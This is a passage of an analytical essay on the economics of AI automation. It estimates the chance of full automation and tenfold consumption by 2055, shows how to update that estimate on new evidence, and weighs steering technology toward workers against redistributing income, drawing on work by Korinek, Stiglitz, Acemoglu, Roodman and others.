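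Uncertainty about the boom could also affect shares more than bonds. In one of Wachter and Wachter's calculations, which assumes that investors moderately dislike risk, the possibility of AI booms raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about 3 points. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure consumption will rise tenfold, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%.

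### What does the technology firms' spending imply?

Wachter and Wachter use the size of investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to infer how much more productive these firms think AI has made their equipment. This assumes that the firms expect their spending to pay off.

| Year | Investment by the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
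| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Some of this money goes to warehouses and offices, and some is spent outside the US, so the comparison with American GDP is approximate.

The calculation assumes that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion invested in 2022, before the boom, would have kept a stock of $620 billion constant. In the model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the equipment's productivity. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want about $1,670 billion of equipment. They must spend $155 billion on replacements in the first year, about $1,050 billion on the increase, and $1,250 billion on replacements over the following three years. The total is about $2,450 billion, which matches the five firms' actual and expected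 investment from 2024 to 2027.

The estimate for 2027 makes up nearly half of that total, and none of the firms has published a formal forecast for that year. The result doesn't depend much on this estimate, since the implied rise in productivity would still be 2.4-fold if investment in 2027 only matched 2026.

The AI sector initially makes up only about 3% of output in the model, so a 2.7-fold rise increases GDP by just 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

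| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment data support only the first row of this table. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty because they had no data to estimate them.

For each year after 2030, they assume a 4% chance of a jump, inferred from share prices. Large American companies pay annual dividends of only about 1% of their share price. If investors want a return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives that growth on average. This calculation probably overstates the expected growth, because many companies also return money by buying back their own shares. It also attributes all of the stock market's optimism to AI.

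The spending reflects what managers believe, and many managers can make the same mistake at once. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Wachter and Wachter also point out that several firms may each be building enough data centres to win a market that only one or two of them can dominate. Spending can also understate demand, because a firm that wants to keep prices high may build less than it could sell.

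In the model, a nearly tenfold rise in output by 2055 would take five jumps, including the first. Together the jumps would multiply output by about 5.4, and thirty years of ordinary growth at 2% a year would multiply it by another 1.8. With Wachter and Wachter's probabilities, five or more jumps happen by 2055 in about 11% of cases. If each jump in 2029 and 2030 had a 20% chance instead of 50%, that 11% would drop to about 5%. Both figures apply to total output, so the chance that the typical household's consumption rises tenfold would be lower.

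## How can the evidence be combined into a probability, and what would change it?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, and then adjust it for what is new. No economy has reached full automation, so the base rate depends on which past cases one considers similar. Steady growth and failed predictions since the Industrial Revolution suggest a low rate, while the acceleration of growth over thousands of years suggests a much higher one.

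### What starting odds does history suggest?

American growth has stayed near 2% a year per person for 150 years, as Jones notes, even though electricity, engines and computers all arrived in that time. None of the five thirty-year periods in that span brought a lasting jump in growth, but five cases are too few to rule one out. A standard correction, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, for the next thirty years. But a jump that began in 2050 would come too late to raise consumption tenfold by 2055. If only jumps in the first half of the period count, the chance is about 7%.

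This calculation assumes that whatever kept growth steady will go on doing so, and economists don't really know what that was. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the modeller builds it in. American income per person kept rising at about the same pace even as population growth, the most natural explanation, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The steadiness could be a coincidence that ends at any time.

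People have also predicted the end of work before. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. Crafts finds in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) that Keynes was right about growth, since British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. But British men with jobs still worked about 35 hours a week, averaged over the whole year, down from 48. Friedman reports in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) that the American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Keynes was extending a real trend, although a straight line through those two figures reaches 25 hours in 2030, not 15.

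Keynes's forecast is weak evidence about automation, because he never predicted that machines would do everything. He thought people would choose free time over more goods. They did to some extent, but they took most of the extra free time in retirement. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and housework over his lifetime than one in 1931. People kept working and buying as they grew richer, which suggests they would find uses for a tenfold rise in consumption too.

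The AI pioneer Herbert Simon came closer to predicting full automation when he wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon expects people to keep the jobs where machines have the smallest advantage, such as work on rough ground or face to face with customers. Simon was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980. Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 59% expected computers with adult human intelligence by 2022.

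These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates from AI researchers. But they count for less now because today's researchers have better evidence than Simon, who was extrapolating from programs that could do very little outside simple puzzles and games. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve.

Over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with a loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and those people have more ideas again. Over most of history, he finds, the growth rate of world population was proportional to population itself. Roodman fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out its random shocks and a smaller term, it is

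growth rate = s × output^0.55

where s is a constant. Each time output doubles, growth becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The last doubling that Roodman reports took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The next would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives 2047 as the median date from the full model, which allows for shocks such as plagues.

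Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman treats the result as a sign that growth could speed up greatly or that the economy could collapse, not as a literal forecast. Recent growth doesn't fit the curve well. A curve of this shape that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 9% in 2026, but the world economy has kept growing at roughly 3%. An older curve for population failed more visibly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, evidently with tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

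The early data may also be too poor to show any curve at all. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Estimated growth rates also depend heavily on the starting figure. If world population rose from 200 million in the year 1 to 450 million in 1500, it grew by 0.054% a year, but if it started at 300 million, it grew only half as fast. Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a one-off change. In a reply to him, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the early figures are very noisy but points out that growth also accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

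In another reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in separate bursts, and that all of them may be behind us. If farming and industry were two random bursts in 10,000 years, the chance of another starting in any given thirty years would be 0.6%. But the economist Robin Hanson, who also models history as a series of bursts, notes that each was faster than the one before, and suggests that after the next one the world economy could double in days or weeks. A history of bursts is therefore not enough reason to dismiss much faster growth. Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with long-run acceleration, which seems fair.

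Catch-up growth offers a more recent precedent. China sustained growth of around 10% a year, with single years near 15%, as Erdil and Besiroglu note. At 10% a year, output rises tenfold in 24 years. Roodman considers such growth temporary, as it was in Japan. China's example shows that a country can build factories, power plants and homes fast enough for a tenfold rise within a generation, but a country already at the technological frontier might not have new technology worth building that fast.

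No formula settles how to average these comparisons, but it helps to make the weights explicit. Suppose someone puts 90% of the weight on the steady growth of the past 150 years, which gives a 7% chance, and 10% on long-run acceleration, which gives a 60% chance of the event by 2055. The combined probability is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 12%. About half of that comes from long-run acceleration, even though this person thinks that theory is probably wrong. Roodman makes a similar argument for taking the long-run curve seriously even if one gives it little weight. Starting odds of very roughly one in ten are therefore defensible before looking at AI itself.

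### What happens when one multiplies the five claims?

One can also build the probability from five claims that people often treat as one when they talk about automating the economy. Each number in the table is the probability that a claim comes true if all the claims above it have. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from data.

| Claim | Higher case | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all desk work early enough | 0.9 | 0.6 |
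| Robots can do nearly all physical work early enough | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Firms in today's rich countries use them for nearly all work by 2055 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Output grows enough for tenfold consumption | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| The typical person gets a large enough share | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **All five (the product)** | **about 25%** | **3%** |

The two estimates for each claim differ by at most 0.3, but the overall probabilities differ eightfold, so people who disagree mildly about each claim can disagree widely about the overall probability. Using the midpoint of each pair gives about 10%.

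After the progress of 2026, 0.6 for desk work looks too low. The lower case is easier to defend for robots, which are much further behind, and for adoption, which voters can delay. A change also matters more when it affects a low probability. Raising the chance of fast enough growth from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the result by 1.5, while raising the chance for desk work from 0.9 to 1 multiplies it by about 1.1.

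Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier claims are true. A common error is to estimate each claim's probability by itself and multiply the results, as if the claims were independent. If AI has a 60% chance of mastering desk work and robots have a 50% chance of mastering physical work, this method gives a 30% chance of both. But AI that can do all desk work can also design robots and write their software. If robots succeed in 80% of the cases where AI masters desk work and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't, their overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of both is 48%.

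The same error can make objections look stronger than they are. If each of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu consider had an independent 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none did would be only 13%. But several matter much more if tasks are strong complements, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. If all nine always did, the chance that none blocked growth would be 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying such probabilities for this reason.

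Links between claims can also lower the combined probability. Rapid automation raises output but can push wages down, so the typical person may be less likely to get a large share of the gains than in an ordinary boom. A separate estimate of the fifth claim's probability, based on how rich countries shared past growth, could therefore be too high.

A long list of steps creates a related problem. Someone might divide adoption into three steps: firms buy the machines, regulators allow them and customers accept them. Multiplying a cautious 0.8 for each step gives 0.51, well below the 0.7 in the table, although the world hasn't changed. A more detailed analysis will give a lower answer unless the person raises the individual probabilities to allow for the links between the steps.

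Another common mistake is to overlook other routes to the same outcome. For example, someone estimating the chance that the typical person will share in the gains might consider only wages and answer 20%. But people could also live on government payments or on income from shares and property. If government payments had a 40% chance of being enough, shares and property had a 30% chance, and all three routes were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough is 66%. The true chance would be lower, because a government unwilling to pay benefits may also be unwilling to spread ownership, but it would still be well above 20%.

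Tenfold consumption could also arrive while people still did much of the work. That outcome wouldn't count here because the event also requires full automation. But anyone who cares mainly about living standards would need to add its probability, and their total would be higher than either product in the table.

### How should doubt about the models change the answer?

In Roodman's model, the chance that output *never* explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure accounts for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equations are wrong. If someone gives the model a 10% chance of being right, and puts the chance of an explosion at 10% if it is wrong, the overall chance of an explosion is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%, and practically all the remaining uncertainty is about the model.

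A confident sceptic should also allow for the chance that their model is wrong. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, tenfold consumption by 2055 is out of reach. Someone who is 80% sure that the simulation is roughly right, and would give the event a 20% chance if it is wrong, should put the overall probability at 4%. At 95% confidence, the figure would still be 1%. A much lower figure would require extraordinary trust in the model, and nobody has tested a growth model under conditions anything like full automation.

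Erdil and Besiroglu give a 50% chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, but they likewise advise against high confidence in that estimate, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Spreading the 50% evenly over the rest of the century gives a chance of about 20% before 2055. This is only a rough check on the table, because consumption could rise tenfold without explosive growth, and the gains from explosive growth might not reach the typical person.

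### What would each path look like by 2030?

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published at Anthropic in September 2026 are more useful than a probability for knowing what to look for. They follow the American economy to 2030 along three paths. All three start from mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of all work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of the total. The paths differ in how fast AI improves and spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

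| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, desk workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

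If growth stayed at its 2030 rate, output would reach ten times its 2026 level in the early 2040s on the extreme path, around 2070 on the substantial one, and around 2120 on the modest one. So even the substantial path, on which the economy grows faster than in the dot-com boom, would miss the 2055 date unless growth sped up again after 2030.

That could happen, because the scenarios leave out advances in robotics. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. They also attach no probabilities to the paths, so being in the middle doesn't make the substantial path the most likely. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers considered the extreme path a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological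 progress. About 10% of the Americans in an accompanying survey gave answers in line with the extreme path, but that figure doesn't measure how likely the path is.

Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. The paper's formulas put the share of work done with AI at the start of 2028 at about 2%, 4% or 7%, and only careful surveys could tell these apart. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. A recession or another shock could hide the early differences in GDP.

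Unemployment is a poor way to tell the paths apart because it depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. If desk workers' pay could fall at once, unemployment on the extreme path would be only 3.1%, lower than without AI, but desk workers would earn 42% less than without it. If their pay adjusted very slowly, unemployment would be 15.2%. The economy could therefore be on the extreme path without mass unemployment. GDP differs much less between these two cases, ending 37% above the no-AI path in the first and 29% above it in the second. Average pay is also a poor sign, because it ends anywhere from 9% below the no-AI path to 30% above it, depending on how easily firms can add capital.

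### How far should one new fact move the probability?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on the fast path / chance of it on the slow path)

Here the fast path means full automation and tenfold consumption both arrive by 2055, and the slow path means at least one doesn't. The higher case in the table of five claims gives the fast path a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

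Suppose someone starts with a 25% probability of the fast path and a 75% probability of the slow one. Out of 400 imaginary cases, 100 are then fast and 300 slow. They might expect American output per hour to grow by more than 5% a year for two years in a row before 2040 in 60% of the fast cases and 5% of the slow ones, which is 60 fast cases and 15 slow ones. The fast path accounts for 60 of those 75 cases, so seeing this growth would raise its probability from 25% to 80%.

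Suppose instead that AI still can't do good open-ended research in 2030. If this has a 30% chance on the fast path and a 60% chance on the slow one, it would occur in 30 of the 100 fast cases and 180 of the 300 slow ones. The odds of the fast path fall from 1:3 to 1:6, and its probability from 25% to 14%. This is a much smaller change, because AI could fail at research in 2030 and still succeed in time.

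The starting point still matters after strong evidence. For someone who starts with the lower case of 3%, the same two years of fast productivity growth would raise the probability only to 27%. Both people should multiply their odds by the same factor of 12, but they would still disagree about whether the fast path was likely.

The result is most sensitive to how likely the observation would be on the slow path. Output per hour can jump as an economy recovers from a recession or when low-paid workers lose their jobs first. If two years above 5% had a 15% chance on the slow path instead of a 5% chance, the probability would rise to 57% rather than 80%. So it is worth spending more time on other possible causes of a striking number than on how well it fits the fast path.

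If seeing something would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower the probability. For example, if productivity growth never stays above 5% for two years before 2040, the probability falls from 25% (odds of 3 to 9) to about 12% (odds of about 1 to 7). People who expect to become more confident whatever happens are making a mistake, because today's probability should equal the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is.

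Several facts with the same cause should also count as roughly one piece of evidence. Suppose the labour share falls, chip makers report record profits and investment in data centres doubles. Each fact might have a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and multiplying all three would turn odds of 1 to 3 into 8 to 3. But a single chip shortage could produce all three, in which case the second and third add little to the first.

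### Which observations would be most informative?

Automated research is likely to give the earliest evidence. The important results are those that specialists adopt and build on in fields where a computer can't check the answer. More proofs or faster programs would now change the probability little, since AI already produces them. Research results are mainly evidence about the first claim, and they give little indication of whether anyone will build enough robots.

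The labour share would also move early, but it is harder to interpret. On Korinek and colleagues' substantial path, it falls by four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. A drop that fast would be hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend, though scarce chips could cause part of it. A falling labour share would raise the probability of widespread automation but lower the probability that the typical person will get rich through wages.

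A cheap general-purpose robot would be stronger evidence, because it would settle most of the second claim and help show how fast machines can multiply. To count, the robot must be cheap even after including supervision, repairs and idle hours, and it must be able to move between jobs. If no such robot existed by 2040, manufacturers would have little time to build enough of them, and full automation by 2055 would become very unlikely.

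Construction times would show whether capital can grow much faster than it does now. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that investment delays wouldn't prevent explosive growth if the world could expand its physical capital by 30% a year. That is twice China's fastest one-year growth, whereas a tenfold rise in thirty years needs 8% a year, a rate China has sustained. The useful evidence would be ordinary projects speeding up together and the whole capital stock growing faster, because the owner of a single factory built in record time may have got parts and power ahead of other projects.

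Fast productivity growth would be the strongest single sign of the fast path, but it could come very late, so slow growth in the early 2030s would be only weak evidence against that path. The table lists the observations in the order they would appear. The ratios are rough judgements of how much more likely each sign in the second column would be on the fast path than on the slow one.

| Observation | Would favour the fast path | Would favour the slow path | Strength of the fast sign | When it could appear |
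|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research results | Specialists regularly adopt AI's answers to open-ended questions | AI still can't do this in 2030 | Weak to moderate, 2 or 3 to 1 | 2027–2030 |
| Labour share | Falls four points or more in four years while chips are plentiful | Stays within a point or two of today's level | Weak, at most 2 to 1 | 2028–2032 |
| Robot cost per hour | Below $5 with all costs included, for most physical jobs | Still above human wages for most jobs in 2040 | Strong, about 8 to 1 | 2030s |
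| Time to build factories | Ordinary chip and power plants take under a year, and a rich country's capital grows by 10% a year | Most still take three years or more | Moderate, about 4 to 1 | Mid-2030s |
| Growth in output per hour | Above 5% for two years running, with no recession just before | Never above 3% for long by 2045 | Strong, about 12 to 1 | Late 2030s to mid-2040s |

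## When is steering technology worth more than redistributing income?

When automation makes a country richer but some of its workers poorer, the government can redistribute income, for example by taxing companies and sending monthly payments to nurses who lost their jobs. It can also steer technology, for example by subsidising software that helps nurses treat more patients instead of machines that replace them.

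In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) analyze when steering is worthwhile by imagining a planner who chooses the technology that firms use. The planner wants to make people as well off as possible, giving each person's well-being a weight. An extra dollar improves a poor person's well-being more than a rich person's.

Suppose a new technology would raise every cleaner's pay by $1,000 a year and lower every consultant's by $1,500, in a country with equal numbers of both. Competing firms would not adopt it, because it reduces output by $500 for each cleaner-consultant pair. But if an extra dollar is worth three times as much to a cleaner as to a consultant, the cleaner's gain counts for twice as much as the consultant's loss. A planner who could not redistribute income would therefore choose the new technology.

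A planner who could move money at no cost would do better to keep the old technology and transfer $1,000 from each consultant to each cleaner. The cleaners would gain as much, and the consultants would lose $500 less. So if redistribution is free, the best policy is to use whatever technology produces the most and share the output.

In practice, taxes lead some people to work less or hide income, and governments need staff to collect and pay out the money. If a third of the tax is lost this way, a consultant has to give up $1,500 for a cleaner to receive $1,000, which is as bad as changing the technology. If more is lost, steering is better. In the model, larger transfers waste more per dollar, and the planner keeps steering until giving up another dollar of output would save only a dollar in transfer costs.

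### What makes an innovation good for workers?

Without transfers, the social value of a small change in technology is

sum over all people of (weight × value of an extra dollar × change in earnings)

A technology's effect on workers' earnings depends mainly on whether it complements their labour. Software that helps a nurse treat more patients raises the value of her time, while a self-driving lorry lowers the value of a driver's. The planner gives more weight to the earnings of poorer workers, and so might even favour a technology that lowered surgeons' pay if it raised the pay of hospital cleaners.

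Labour's share of a product's price determines how much of any extra spending on it reaches workers. Suppose an innovation leads people to spend $1 million more on childcare. If staff receive 80% of the price, they get $800,000. If people spent the money on data storage instead, and staff received 10%, workers would get $100,000.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek adds that the size of the market and how much more customers buy when prices fall also matter. If a new tool lets barbers give 10% more haircuts an hour, their total hours fall by about 5% if customers buy only 5% more haircuts, but rise by about 9% if customers buy 20% more.

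A technology affects workers through the prices they pay as well as through their jobs. In the version of the model with many goods, the planner therefore takes the change in each person's earnings and subtracts the change in the cost of what that person buys. An innovation that cuts a driver's pay by $500 but makes her groceries $800 cheaper leaves her $300 better off.

### Robots, better machines and automated tasks

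Korinek and Stiglitz apply the model to a robot that can do everything a worker does, so its price sets a ceiling on wages. A tax on robots raises that ceiling. A small tax barely reduces output, so it is worthwhile if the planner values an extra dollar for workers more than one for owners.

A larger robot tax reduces output. The table applies the paper's formulas to an economy where workers earn $50,000 without robots, ordinary capital earns 30% of income, and robots then become available for $20,000 a year. The robot tax in the third row gives workers the highest income.

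| Policy | Income per worker | Owners' income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| A tax high enough to keep robots out | $50,000 | $21,000 |
| No tax | $20,000 | $182,000 |
| Robot tax of about $8,600, with the revenue going to workers | $75,000 | $79,000 |
| No robot tax, but a transfer of $55,000 from owners to each worker | $75,000 | $126,000 |

The robots are so cheap that workers gain more from a share of the tax revenue than from protection against robots. If a robot cost $40,000, the best tax for workers would keep robots out. A direct transfer gives workers as much as the robot tax does and leaves owners $47,000 better off, if no money is lost in the transfer. Owners would do better under the robot tax only if the transfer wasted more than about 46% of what they paid. These amounts depend on firms being able to get as many robots as they want at the same price. Without the tax, they would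 use about twenty per worker.

When engineers can make either machines or workers more effective, the better choice for workers depends on how easily capital can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, making machines 10% more effective relative to workers lowers the return on capital by 9% relative to wages, because better machines make the workers who run them scarce. If the elasticity is 2, the same improvement raises the return on capital by 5% relative to wages. So when capital and labour are complements, an AI assistant that makes workers more effective can help owners more than workers, even though assistants are a standard example of worker-friendly AI.

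In the third application, the planner decides how many tasks machines should do. Suppose output peaks at 100 when machines do 40% of tasks, with 40 going to owners and 60 to workers. Limiting machines to 30% of tasks lowers output to 97.9 but raises workers' income to 68.5. Owners lose 10.6 and workers gain 8.5, so 20% of what owners lose is wasted.

Now suppose machines have become so plentiful that output is highest when they do 95% of tasks. Limiting them to 85% would cost owners 15.8 and give workers 9, so 43% of what owners lose would be wasted. If taxes waste 30% of what they take, limiting automation is a better way to help workers than redistribution in the first economy, but not in this one.

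Steering can also correct choices that firms make to keep wages down. Firms produce more with specialised workers, but those workers are hard to replace and can demand higher pay. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, firms therefore choose less specialised and less productive methods than a planner who cared enough about workers would. This is a better argument for steering than a general wish to protect jobs because it doesn't require giving up productivity.

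### Why the value of steering rises and then falls

As machines take over what workers can do, workers need larger transfers, and each extra dollar of transfers wastes more. This makes it more valuable to steer technology toward raising wages. But wages also become a smaller part of the economy, so the same percentage rise in wages brings workers less money. Korinek and Stiglitz find that the growing waste matters more at first, but that beyond a certain threshold the shrinking share of wages matters more, and the government should rely increasingly on redistribution.

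The table shows a policy that raises wages by 5%. The amounts lost through transfers are hypothetical and illustrate how the threshold works. The last column multiplies the money workers receive by the loss the government avoids by not using transfers.

| Labour share | Extra pay, share of GDP | Lost for each dollar transferred | Loss avoided by steering, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 10 cents | 0.3% |
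| 40% | 2% | 40 cents | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 60 cents | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 80 cents | 0.2% |

In this example, steering is most valuable at a labour share of around 40%. The real threshold could be much higher or lower, depending on how quickly the waste from transfers grows. Part of that waste might even shrink, because when taxes and benefits discourage people from working, little output is lost if their work produces little. The threshold would then come sooner than in the table.

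Economic growth strengthens the case for redistribution further. Suppose output rises tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. A 5% rise in wages would then be worth 0.25% of the larger GDP, or 2.5% of today's GDP, slightly less than the 3% it is worth now. But a transfer of 3% of the larger GDP would be worth 30% of today's GDP.

Steering would have to raise wages by 20% to make up for the fall in total wages from 60% to 50% of today's GDP. That would be very hard if firms could replace workers with cheap robots. A transfer of 1% of future GDP would be enough to make up for the same loss.

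Some steering would still be useful after wages stopped mattering, because technology can also improve people's lives directly, by curing a disease or making a job less dull. The planner in the model counts these effects as well as income. If people dislike even the first hour of work, they stop working once pay falls low enough, and the planner then chooses technology only for how it improves life outside work. If they enjoy the first few hours, they keep working those hours for no pay, and the planner also tries to make the work more enjoyable.

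### The case for redirecting AI

Daron Acemoglu, whose low estimate of AI's effect on growth is now out of date, makes a separate argument about its direction. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. They divide technologies into five types:

- **Labour-augmenting:** an electric cable stripper lets an electrician do the same work faster.
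- **Capital-augmenting:** a better cable stripper replaces the old one.
- **Automating:** a robot installs the cables.
- **Expertise-levelling:** a clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen, which used to take a nurse, a laboratory and a doctor.
- **Task-creating:** fibre-optic networks and automatic heating systems require electricians with new skills.

In their view, only technologies that create new tasks are clearly good for workers. Other technologies can lower some workers' pay even when they raise output. A faster cable stripper can reduce electricians' earnings if the price of installing cables falls by more than the amount of work grows.

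This argument has considerable historical support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had job specialties that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share of American income rose during the first eighty years of the twentieth century despite much automation, and they consider new tasks the main reason. But new tasks don't necessarily help the people whose work machines have taken over. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while many of the new jobs required a degree.

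Acemoglu and colleagues think firms invest too little in pro-worker AI, partly because firms expect automation to be more profitable and partly because many AI researchers see building machines that outperform people at everything as the field's highest goal. They consider nine policy directions, including investing in health care and education, reforming taxes, and giving workers property rights over their expertise, which AI companies use to train their models.

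They also argue that AI will usually be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a replacement has to be nearly flawless. A doctor can benefit from a tool that is often wrong as long as she can spot its mistakes. The argument applies to much of today's AI but weakens as AI gets more reliable. New tasks protect workers only if people can learn them before machines do. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them. Steering technology therefore looks much better for an economy that still needs people for many tasks than for one close to full automation.

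### Can governments identify worker-friendly technology?

A government can hardly know what a technology will do to wages before anyone has invented it. Korinek acknowledges this as one of the main difficulties with steering in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Economists can disagree about the effect even after the technology exists. Korinek gives Uber and Lyft as examples of innovations that increase the demand for labour, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker.

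The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 170% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Relative to average pay, drivers as a group therefore earned about 2.2 times as much as before. Yet many existing drivers probably lost money, because anyone with a car and a phone could now compete with them. The two classifications differ partly over whether to count the newcomers' gains or the existing drivers' losses, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

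How an employer uses a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant called Empowerment Companion, which advises cleaners during a job, such as on how to remove a grease stain, and then checks the result with a camera. They suspect it is technically similar to the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. A government could subsidise the assistant as worker-friendly and later find employers using it to watch their staff.

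Some forms of steering depend much less on predicting technology. Korinek points out that governments often tax labour more heavily than other inputs to production, which encourages firms to replace workers even when machines are no more productive. Cutting taxes on wages would weaken that incentive across the economy without requiring officials to judge each invention. Public hospitals and schools can also test a tool on a small scale before buying more of it. The difficulty of predicting technology is therefore a good argument against banning or subsidising particular inventions early, but a weak one against steering in general.

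### Does competition between countries defeat steering?

If one country limits automation, its exporters may lose customers to foreign firms that face no such limits. A car factory that has to employ people for work that robots do elsewhere will struggle to match foreign prices. A small country also has little influence over what the large AI companies develop.

This objection has less force for services that people have to use where they live. A hospital in Denmark doesn't compete with one in China for most patients, so Denmark can decide how its hospitals use AI without losing much business to other countries. Steering also doesn't always slow growth. If a government pays for research into tools that make nurses more productive, other countries can copy the tools, but its own nurses still benefit. However, each country may spend too little on such research, because much of the benefit goes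 to people abroad.

Competition can also make redistribution harder, since owners may move their money to countries with lower taxes, so foreign rivals alone are not a reason to prefer redistribution. They are a reason against limits on automation whose effect on output grows every year. A limit that reduces output by 2% once sets the economy back about a year of ordinary growth, while one that cuts growth from 8% to 6% a year leaves the economy about 43% smaller after thirty years than it would have been.

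### Is a job worth more than its pay?

If paid work is valuable in itself, replacing lost wages with an equal payment leaves people worse off. Korinek cites studies in which people who lost their jobs suffered worse physical and mental health, withdrew from social life and had more family problems. A job also gives people a daily routine, status and a sense of purpose. Firms have some reason to consider these benefits, because people accept lower pay for pleasant work. But Korinek and Stiglitz argued in a 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* that firms still give them too little weight.

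These studies describe people who lost their jobs while most others kept theirs. Someone who becomes unemployed usually loses income and may feel that she has failed, which is different from living well in a society where few people need to work. Many pensioners live without paid work and don't feel they have failed. So the evidence is a good reason to avoid sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to preserve paid work forever.

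It also matters which jobs a policy preserves. Keeping people in dangerous or boring work that a machine could do gives them an income and perhaps some company, but a transfer and a local sports club might do more for them. Steering technology towards jobs people enjoy avoids this problem, though officials would have to judge both what people enjoy and what technology will do.

### The case for automating and sharing the gains

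The main alternative to steering technology is to let firms automate whatever is profitable and use part of the extra output to compensate the losers. In the simplest version of this argument, from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others', but total output grows, so taxes on the winners can leave every group better off. The paper assumes that people work the same hours whatever they earn, so taxing wages doesn't reduce output. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, likewise concluded that, under plausible conditions, governments could compensate the losers without distorting the economy.

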